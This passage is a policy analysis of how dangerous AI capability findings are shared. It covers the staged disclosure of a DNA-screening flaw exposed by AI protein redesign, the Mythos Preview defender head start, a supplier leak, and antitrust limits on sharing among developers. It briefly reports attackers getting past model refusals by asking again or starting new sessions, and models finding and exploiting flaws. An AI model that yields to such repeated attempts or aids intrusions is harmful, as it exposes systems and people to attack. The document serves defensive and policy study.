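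Horvitz and Wittmann first approached two large DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Thousands of redesigned versions passed the companies' checks. They then shared a short paper with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity officials at the White House science office, according to Microsoft Research. One official called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) adds that the National Security Council's biosecurity lead brought the paper to a workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

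The team also had to decide whom else it could safely tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes the team's rule of thumb, which was to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Telling such people added little risk, and many of them could help. The rule would work less well for a finding that a hostile expert could repeat just as quickly, so the team still had to judge people's intentions.

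The makers of the screening software produced a first fix within a week or two, but it dealt with one toxin and the team didn't know whether it would work for others. The team then spent about ten months confidentially testing and improving the software against more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 proteins before telling the rest of the industry.

| When | Who learned of the flaw | What they received |
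|---|---|---|
| From late 2023 | Two DNA makers, a few officials and workshop participants | The finding, and in some cases the first paper |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Makers of screening software | Test sequences, so that they could build and check fixes |
| About July 2024 | Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations | The flaw, details of the fix and where to get the updated software |
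| December 2024 | The public | A preprint without the most sensitive details |
| October 2025 | The public, and researchers who apply | A fuller paper in *Science*, with restricted access to the rest |

This resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which the team deliberately copied after consulting Microsoft's security staff. Most DNA makers waited until the fix was ready. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the industry group, said members were grateful that the team had kept the flaw secret until it knew how to respond.

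### How much the fix improved detection

Before most vendors updated their DNA screening software, detection rates varied widely between products. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one product flagged only about 23% of the redesigned proteins, and that in some cases the software caught none of the versions of ricin. After the updates, average detection rose to 72%.

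Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, report a much higher average of 97% after the fix. This figure covers only the redesigned proteins that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the originals, while the 72% covers all the redesigned proteins, including many that would probably be harmless because the changes had broken them. The 97% is more useful for safety, although it depends on the predictions being right.

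Nobody has made the proteins to test them. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said laboratory tests would be an important check, but treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported that the updated screening software had largely held up in a harder test.

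The fix does nothing about DNA sellers that don't screen orders, and Ticong reports that some still don't. It may also become outdated quickly. Diggans wants the study repeated about every six months because AI design tools keep improving, so the industry might have to go through the same cycle of private warning and repair many times.

The team could also keep the flaw secret for ten months much more safely than most software researchers could, because few people were probably looking for it. Diggans told Michigan Public that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and the number of people trying to misuse its products may be close to zero. An AI developer that finds a new hacking ability can't assume that so few people are looking, since criminals and governments search for software flaws every day.

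### Who may see the data now

The screening companies had a fix within weeks, but the researchers spent 18 months to two years working out what to publish. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave them contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the data, while others thought the possible harm was too great to share anything. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce.

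The solution was to publish most of the study and restrict the rest. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls three tiers of material:

1. The redesigned protein sequences.
2. The sequences together with a record of which ones the software caught.
3. The computer code.

The authors chose what to restrict by asking how much each item would help an attacker who already had all the public information. This let them release more than they had planned, because much of the material added little to what anyone could already find. The same question would work for AI findings, though the answer would change whenever a developer released a stronger model.

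Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS told Microsoft Research that most people with a recognised institution and a good reason should get access. Rejected applicants receive a list of reasons and can dispute them. OpenAI and Anthropic have not promised the same to defenders who apply for their cyber models.

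Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that IBBIS can release material once the risk falls, and that another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. IBBIS is therefore not completely independent of the company whose discovery it guards, but it sells no AI model and has no obvious commercial reason to prefer one applicant to another.

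### Why the DNA study went better

The three cases differ on four points that seem to have decided how well restricted sharing worked.

| | Bird flu papers | Botulinum toxin | DNA screening study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a small, known group that could act? | No. Flu laboratories and health agencies in many countries had a claim | Partly. A few specialist laboratories could have tested treatments | Yes. A few companies made the screening software |
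| Did a fix exist? | No | The discoverers thought not, but an existing antitoxin worked | Yes, within weeks |
| Who vetted requests for the details? | Nobody | No independent body | IBBIS |
| When would secrecy end? | Nobody set a date | When a treatment existed | The flaw became public after companies had adopted the fix. Restricted data can follow when the risk falls |

The fix probably mattered most, because it gave the early recipients something to do and gave everyone a natural point to stop keeping the secret. It depended on a bottleneck, since customers usually have to buy custom DNA from a company that can check the order. The bird flu papers had no equivalent, so even if the US government had built a secure channel, the people using it would have had no quick way to make the details safe.

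A warning achieves much less when no one who receives it can act on it. Some years before the Microsoft study, other researchers found that an AI tool for drug discovery could also propose thousands of likely chemical weapons. They published the warning but withheld the chemical structures. Relman told Michigan Public that even the DNA study, which produced a fix, left people wondering what they should do next.

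Dangerous AI findings in biology can resemble either the DNA study or the bird flu papers. If a model can help someone evade DNA screening, the developer can tell the screening companies and give them time to respond. If the model can guide a person through making a virus, no outside company can patch the problem. The developer can strengthen its safeguards and warn health agencies, but the knowledge remains dangerous. A single rule for every biological finding would therefore hold some back too long and release others too early.

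Vetting also takes time to set up. The DNA team designed its scheme after making the discovery, and the fix was in use long before the scheme was ready. An AI developer with a few weeks before a launch would need an organisation like IBBIS to be ready in advance. Alexanian wants to build this kind of service so that, before publishing, AI developers can tell the people who need to respond.

### Does withholding slow down defence?

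The main objection to restricted access is that defenders need the same information as attackers. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) makes this objection to a recent proposal to sort biological data by risk and limit access to the most dangerous data. Early in the pandemic, scientists studied how the virus entered human cells and escaped antibodies. Those results could help someone design a worse virus, so the proposed rules might have restricted much of the work just when vaccine researchers needed it.

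The older cases partly support the objection. The US board reversed its advice on bird flu partly because the details would help people track the virus. The botulinum papers gave the public an exaggerated view of the threat until other scientists tested the toxin, and wider access might have corrected it sooner. Withholding can also make a warning less persuasive. Alexanian found that biologists took the DNA study more seriously than earlier papers on AI risks because it included real data.

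Supporters of controls reply that almost all biological data and tools would stay open. They want legitimate users to have access to the rest, rather than keeping it secret. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with criteria for identifying legitimate users and methods for verifying them. It argues that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tools, which a public download does not.

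The DNA study supports this reply, at least for defenders the team already knew. The makers of screening software got the test data early and improved their products before the findings were public. If secrecy held anyone back, it was people outside the group, such as a developer of a new screening method whom Microsoft had never heard of. That developer had to wait for the preprint, and then for IBBIS to open its scheme, to get the data needed to test the method.

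The objection is therefore much stronger in an outbreak, when nobody can predict which laboratory will make the useful discovery and a delay of days can lead to more deaths. Any scheme for restricting biological data would need a rule for opening it quickly in an emergency. In calmer periods, the harm from restriction depends on how long applicants wait and how many qualified people the reviewers turn away, and IBBIS could measure both.

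## How much protection does a head start buy before it leaks?

A head start ends when the developer releases the model as planned, the model or the finding leaks, or attackers get a comparable model elsewhere, whichever comes first. The developer controls only the planned release date. If it plans to hold a model back for a year but another company publishes the weights of a similar one after five months, defenders get only five months, and any flaws they haven't fixed by then are open to attack.

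The planned head start with Claude Mythos Preview was short. The public got Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. The first partners had a few weeks more than that, while the roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had at most a week. Both groups could keep their lead over attackers for longer, but only while Fable 5's filters held.

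### What defenders fixed in the time they had

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic. Most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found two versions earlier.

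Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. It was waiting to publish details until users had installed the patches. The 10,000 figure therefore measures how much there was to fix and gives little indication of how much safer anyone had become.

The figures for open-source software are more informative. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects itself and published what happened at each step:

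| Step | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| Security researchers checked them | 1,752 |
| They turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Researchers agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The 530 include some unchecked flaws, because a few maintainers asked to get the model's reports directly. If the checked flaws are typical, nearly 3,900 of the original 6,202 would prove serious, and maintainers had patched about 2% of that number.

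Anthropic gives three reasons for the low count. Most reports were still well inside the usual 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing flaws were overloaded. The third reason matters most for anyone planning a head start. For each flaw, a person has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Maintainers were already handling many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

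More scanning doesn't help much at that point, because it only lengthens the queue. Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. A long queue is also a risk, because anyone who stole it would learn about hundreds of flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

Companies that own their code can patch faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, mainly because they didn't have to persuade anyone else to make the fixes. They used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so this protection didn't depend on early access to Mythos. The figure covers flaws of every severity, and many may have been minor.

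Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The wolfSSL project has fixed its code, but each device stays exposed until its maker passes on the patch.

Repairs sped up later in the year. In June Anthropic said it would shift its support from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them, and that many partners now used the model to write patches. By 3 November large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But the rush to install fixes also seemed to be partly responsible for outages that US policymakers were examining, according to Johnson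 (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

Most of this repair work came after the nine weeks were over. The head start was long enough to find the flaws and start fixing them, which is worth something, but much too short to finish the repairs.

### How soon attackers get a comparable model

An attacker who can't use a restricted model can wait for an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long that wait is. AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested the models on multi-step attacks against simulated networks. One imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

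GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

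AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders. Counting from 7 April, an open-weight model of Mythos Preview's level would arrive between early August and early November 2026. An organisation that joined Glasswing in June would have had two to five months left to prepare. One that applied when Anthropic opened its three tiers in October would have had a month at most.

These dates are rough. AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones released up to February, and it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The figure for simulated networks is also based on few tests.

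A later result fits the estimate. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due out later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models. Mythos Preview had been public knowledge for only about three months, so a lag of four months or more would predict this gap. The Decoder also reads the Kimi result as consistent with AISI's range.

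An open-weight model gives an attacker some advantages that a closed model of equal skill doesn't. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one Opus run.

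Closed competitors can shorten the head start too. AISI recorded large jumps in both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, so Anthropic apparently led OpenAI by only weeks. OpenAI could monitor its users and block dangerous requests, which an open-weight developer can't do. But some criminals buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

Attackers also don't need to match the restricted model to do damage. In June more than 100 security experts asked the US government to lift its directive against Anthropic's models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons but "not uniquely good at these tasks" (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Many of them used other models for the same work, including open-source ones. They had a reason to play down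 the danger because they wanted the tools back, but Anthropic also says that widely available models can find large numbers of flaws. A head start therefore protects best against attacks that only the new model makes possible, such as chaining several obscure flaws together.

### Leaks of models and findings

The draft blog post that Anthropic left exposed in March revealed little beyond the existence of Mythos. A more serious leak followed in April. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed where the model was hosted based on Anthropic's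 past habits, which they had learned about from data hackers stole from Mercor, an AI training company. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that they exploited shared accounts and access keys belonging to companies authorized to test security.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, without confirming the access. But The Next Web notes that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the basic claim is probably true. By these accounts, the group was curious about unreleased models and didn't use this one for hacking.

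The weak point was a supplier, so more organisations could leak than the 50 listed partners, and even more people could. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that every addition made a leak more likely. He also said that if a random online forum had the model, China must already have it. No public evidence supports that, but a foreign spy agency that got in would have good reason to keep quiet.

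Officials can also reveal findings. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, said at a public hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Twelve days later an official told the Associated Press that one of Anthropic's models had found flaws in classified systems. The NSA declined to comment. Neither Warner nor the official said what the flaws were, so an attacker could not have used their statements directly. But any foreign government could learn from them that the systems had serious flaws, which the agencies may not have finished repairing.

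These cases show that leaks happen, but not how often. The earlier leaks from software embargoes don't give a rate for AI models either, because a leaked model can be used to find thousands of flaws, rather than the single flaw that a leaked report usually describes.

### A worked example: how many organisations should know?

Adding recipients protects more systems but makes a leak more likely. A simple model shows this tradeoff. All its numbers are made up for illustration.

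Suppose the early recipients fix a fraction *a* of the remaining flaws each week, and each recipient has the same small chance λ of leaking in any week. With *n* recipients, the total leak rate is *h* = *n* × λ. The embargo lasts *L* weeks, and a leak ends the protected period at once.

A given flaw counts as repaired in time if somebody fixes it before both the leak and the end of the embargo. The chance that it is still unfixed and still secret after *t* weeks is e^(−(a+h)t). Multiplying that by *a* and adding it up from week 0 to week *L* gives the expected share repaired:

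a/(a+h) × (1 − e^(−(a+h)L))

The first part is the chance that the repair comes before a leak when there is no time limit. The second part lowers that chance because the embargo ends after *L* weeks.

With *a* = 0.1, λ = 0.002 and *L* = 13 (about the usual 90 days), a single recipient would leak about once in ten years. If nobody leaked, the recipients would repair about 73% of the flaws in time.

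| Recipients | Chance of a leak within 13 weeks | Share repaired in time | Share of exposed systems covered | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 66% | 30% | 20% |
| 50 | 73% | 46% | 60% | 28% |
| 200 | 99% | 20% | 80% | 16% |

Total protection is the share of systems covered multiplied by the share of those that are repaired. The middle-sized circle gives the most protection, because ten recipients keep the secret well but leave most systems out, while 200 cover most systems but can expect a leak after about two and a half weeks.

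The coverage figures assume the developer starts with the organisations that protect the most systems, so the first ten add 30 percentage points and the last 150 add only 20. If the last 150 were as valuable as the first ten, the case for including them would be much stronger.

The best size also depends on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | 10 recipients | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
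|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 28% | 16% |
| Each recipient half as likely to leak | 21% | 34% | 26% |
| Each recipient a tenth as likely to leak | 22% | 41% | 48% |
| Repairs twice as fast | 26% | 39% | 27% |
| Embargo twice as long | 24% | 30% | 16% |

When recipients are very reliable, the largest circle works best, so better security makes it reasonable to include more organisations. Doubling the embargo hardly helps the two larger circles because the secret has usually leaked before the extra weeks begin. For 50 recipients, doubling the speed of repair helps more than halving the risk of a leak, which is relevant to Glasswing, where maintainers were the bottleneck.

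The example leaves out the third way a head start can end, when attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. Adding a constant risk of this, with an average wait of 24 weeks (about the middle of AISI's range), lowers the three results to 16%, 24% and 15% but doesn't change their order.

It also treats recipients as alike, though a browser maker can protect far more people than a bank can. The risk of a leak varies too, because some organisations have a few trained staff on locked-down computers while others have thousands of employees and a long chain of contractors. A developer choosing recipients would need to compare how many people each one can protect with how likely it is to leak, and might well turn down a large company in favour of a small open-source project.

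A real leak rarely destroys all the protection at once. If a few curious people get into a hosted model, as in April, attackers elsewhere gain nothing unless those people share what they get. Posting the weights online, however, gives everyone permanent access. Defenders also keep working after a leak, often faster than before, and organisations outside the circle learn that they need to act. The example doesn't account for either effect.

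The repair rate is the weakest assumption. A constant rate of 0.1 per week means half the flaws are fixed in about seven weeks, however many there are. Open-source maintainers were far slower than that in the spring. More recipients could speed up repairs by bringing in more engineers, or slow them down by sending the same few volunteers duplicate bug reports.

### Ways to limit leaks

The simplest way to limit the damage from a leak is to give each recipient less. A hospital can prepare from a warning alone, and a leak of that warning would help attackers very little. Claude Security applies the same idea to the model itself. But recipients can't check or extend what they receive, so a skilled researcher given only a summary can contribute little.

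Hosting the model also helps, because a developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can cut off a compromised account. But the developer first has to notice the problem. The group in the April case had reportedly been using the model for two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published.

The developer can log who used the model, when and for what, and look for unusual patterns, such as a supplier's account that is active at odd hours or working on unfamiliar software. Logs are much less useful when many people share an account, as Hackread reported they did at the suppliers, because nobody can tell an intruder from a colleague. Individual logins tied to particular devices would have made the group's task harder and let Anthropic shut out one person without cutting off a whole company.

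The developer can mark each copy of a document by making small changes that don't affect the meaning, such as different wording or rounding, and recording which recipient got which version. If a copy appears online, the developer can use the changes to trace it to a recipient. Recipients who know about the marks have a reason to be careful. But marks don't survive a paraphrase, and two recipients who compare copies can find and remove the differences. Marks also identify the source only after a leak, so they do more to prevent the next leak than to preserve the current head start.

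Staged notice means telling a few recipients first and adding others later. In the worked example, telling ten organisations first and the other 40 four weeks later gives total protection of about 29%, compared with 28% for telling all 50 on the first day. The gain is small because the 40 lose four weeks of repair time. It is larger when the later group couldn't have used those weeks. For example, a water company that can only install patches loses almost nothing by learning about the flaws when the patches are nearly ready.

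Vetting staff covers identity checks, background checks and limits on how many people at each organisation may log in. Anthropic already requires the last two for Red Team Access. Such rules reduce λ, the leak risk of each recipient, and the second table suggests that a large enough reduction could justify a much larger group of recipients. The rules have to cover contractors as well as employees, and the April leak suggests that contractors are easier to forget.

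All of these measures take time to set up, which shortens the head start. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. No developer could screen that many in a few months with the methods it used to screen 50. Most of them can realistically either use products that don't give them direct access to the model or wait for general release.

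### Did attacks rise once the capabilities spread?

The answer from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed over the autumn. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). At the start of November, the agency's head warned of a coming "unprecedented rise" in incidents, though Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws being found. On 24 November, three NCSC staff members wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

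The later statement seems to contradict the earlier ones. The agency may have received more reports by then, since victims often take weeks to notice a break-in. It may also have been counting different things, because an attack can use AI without exploiting any newly found flaw.

In fact, most of these attacks did that. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers were using automated frameworks, originally built for testing a company's own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The frameworks work quickly, try everything and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can detect them, although later versions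 may be stealthier. The agency thought that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that shows how little skill an attacker needs. The attacker named the target and asked an AI model to find a way in, without saying where to look. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a common type of database flaw. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike said such attackers often use older models with weak safeguards and start a new session if the model refuses.

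A Reuters survey of 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms also points to a sharp rise in October (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Most of the firms reported large increases in breaches, many of them increases of 30% to 100% over October 2025 or the rest of 2026.

| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
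| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat, though billable hours rose 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

The firms count different things, compare them with different periods, and sell services that are in greater demand during a surge. A firm that won new customers during the year would also see more incidents even if the number per customer stayed the same. Still, a real rise is the most likely explanation, because so many firms in several countries reported increases. Its severity is less certain. Rapid7's severe incidents stayed level while minor break-ins increased, which fits the NCSC's description of fast, cheap attacks on neglected systems.

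This doesn't show that the head start failed, because Glasswing's partners were mainly looking for unknown flaws in important software, while the attackers described by the NCSC mostly used known weaknesses and forgotten passwords. Even if the partners had fixed every flaw they found, many of the autumn's victims would still have been exposed. A plain warning to fix the basics would have helped those victims, and it didn't need to be secret. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a public one in June.

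The figures don't show that it succeeded either. Severe incidents may have stayed level at Rapid7 because software makers had fixed the worst flaws in time, or because few attackers yet had a model that could exploit them. Without Glasswing, there might have been many more attacks on unknown flaws, or about the same number. The publicity around Mythos may even have encouraged some attackers to try AI tools sooner. Nobody can observe the same autumn without the head start, and too much else changed between April and October for a comparison of the two months to isolate its effect.

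Anthropic's partners joined in April, June and October, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing attacks on software that Mythos scanned early with attacks on similar software that it scanned later. They would need to adjust for Anthropic picking the most important software first, because attackers also prefer important software.

A more direct test would use the flaws themselves. When a strong open-weight model comes out, AISI or another tester could run it on versions of the software from before April 2026 and count how many of the flaws it finds that partners have since fixed. Without the repairs, attackers with the new model would have had those flaws too. If the model finds most of the repaired flaws, the early repairs prevented a great deal of possible harm. If it finds very few, there are two possible explanations. Either the flaws are too difficult for it and the head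 start has not ended, or it finds different flaws and the repairs gave less protection than their number suggests.

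## Does selective sharing harm competition?

Early access to a finding or a model can be commercially valuable as well as protective, which raises three concerns. Rival developers that exchange findings might start coordinating their prices or launches. A developer might favour some customers or shut out a competitor. A government that helps choose early recipients might give some companies an advantage over their rivals. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, but it rarely limits a developer's choice of customers and hardly limits a government's choices at all.

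### What rival developers may tell each other

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing whatever the justification, but they judge an exchange of information under the "rule of reason", weighing its likely harm to competition against its benefits. The harm tends to be greater when few companies compete, when the information concerns the future, and when it identifies individual companies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a court would look closely at what they told each other.

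In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, an exchange of planned prices normally breaks the law whatever its effect, while most other exchanges break it only if they are likely to harm competition. The EU's highest court held in 2009, in a case about Dutch mobile phone companies, that a single meeting can be enough to break the law. Courts also presume that a company has used what it heard, even if it only listened.

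The table applies these principles to AI. Its ratings are estimates based on how the law treats other industries.

| Information | Use to a rival's safety team | Use to a rival's sales team | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak or security flaw | Block it in its own model | Very little | Low |
| The capability threshold at which a developer adds safeguards | Check its own threshold | Little, if each company sets its own | Low |
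| How the safeguards work | Copy them | Estimate what they cost and how many customers they annoy | Low to moderate |
| Scores for an unreleased model | Look for the same ability in its own model | Judge how far ahead the other company is | Moderate |
| Planned release date | Little | Time its own launch, or stop hurrying | High |
| Prices, costs and customer lists | None | Match prices or divide up customers | Very high |

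Scores are the difficult case because they are useful to both teams. One solution is to give the scores to a third party, such as a safety institute, which could warn the other developers that an unnamed model had crossed a threshold. With so few developers, though, the others might guess whose model it was.

US agencies have long treated technical security information as fairly safe to share. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said in a joint statement on cyber threats that antitrust law should not prevent genuine sharing of security information, because technical data such as a malware signature is very different from prices or business plans. A jailbreak prompt fits that description well. A score showing that a company's next model can break into banks is also technical, but it reveals a good deal about an upcoming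 product. The statement is only guidance, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies don't violate antitrust law when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures in line with the Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The Act doesn't protect price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans. Its definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so it probably covers the individual flaws that a model finds. It is much less clear whether the definition covers evidence that a model is good at finding flaws, and it doesn't cover findings about biology.

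The Act's protection has also become unreliable. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for a few weeks. In February 2026 Congress renewed it retroactively until the end of September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Another short-term extension expires on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

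These gaps affect what companies do. A security executive quoted in Alger's (2026) *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* said that some organisations stopped sharing threat information altogether during the 2025 lapse, until they were sure the protections were back.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Leading AI developers already have a private channel for sharing findings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

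- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as people trying to steal or manipulate a model.
- "Capabilities of concern", such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and the ability to act autonomously.

The third category covers dangerous capability findings, so a member can warn rival members before it tells the public. But the agreement is voluntary, and the information goes only to members. A developer outside the Forum might have a model with the same capability and never get the warning.

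The Frontier Model Forum's lawyers helped to keep the scope of sharing narrow. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also gave the Forum's own assessment that its legal arrangements ensured compliance with antitrust law.

Members have also used the channel to protect their business. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its model on a better model's answers. This copying can spread dangerous abilities to developers with weaker safeguards. It also produces cheaper competitors, so the companies would have a reason to stop it even if it were harmless.

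### Why a joint delay is riskier than an exchange of findings

Suppose one developer tells another that its new model can break into hospital networks. The second developer tests its own model, finds the same ability and postpones its launch by two months. The companies have probably done nothing unlawful if each made its own decision. But if they promised each other to wait until March, they have agreed to keep products off the market. Neither has to fear losing customers to the other during the delay, so customers lose the benefit of that competition.

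Good intentions are a weak defence in competition cases. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding on price would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though the companies had not fixed any prices.

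But a joint delay may be the most useful thing rivals could agree on, because if one developer waits alone, a competitor's release can cut short the head start this gives.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust exemption so that developers could slow down together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same criticism from the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes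 that the companies hold structured safety talks instead.

AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because US law lets companies watch each other and make similar choices. Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which one company's restraint shames the others into following, depends on that freedom. That strategy is a little riskier in Europe, where the Commission's guidelines warn that companies can sometimes use public announcements to signal their plans to competitors.

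### The bills in Congress

Two proposals would exempt both exchanges of findings and joint delays. Representative Bob Latta drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) in June. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July.

The Senate bill would let companies share information about a defined list of AI security risks, including models that substantially help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The companies would have to act in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. A recipient would also need internal controls to prevent any other use of the information. If sued, the companies would have to prove they met these conditions.

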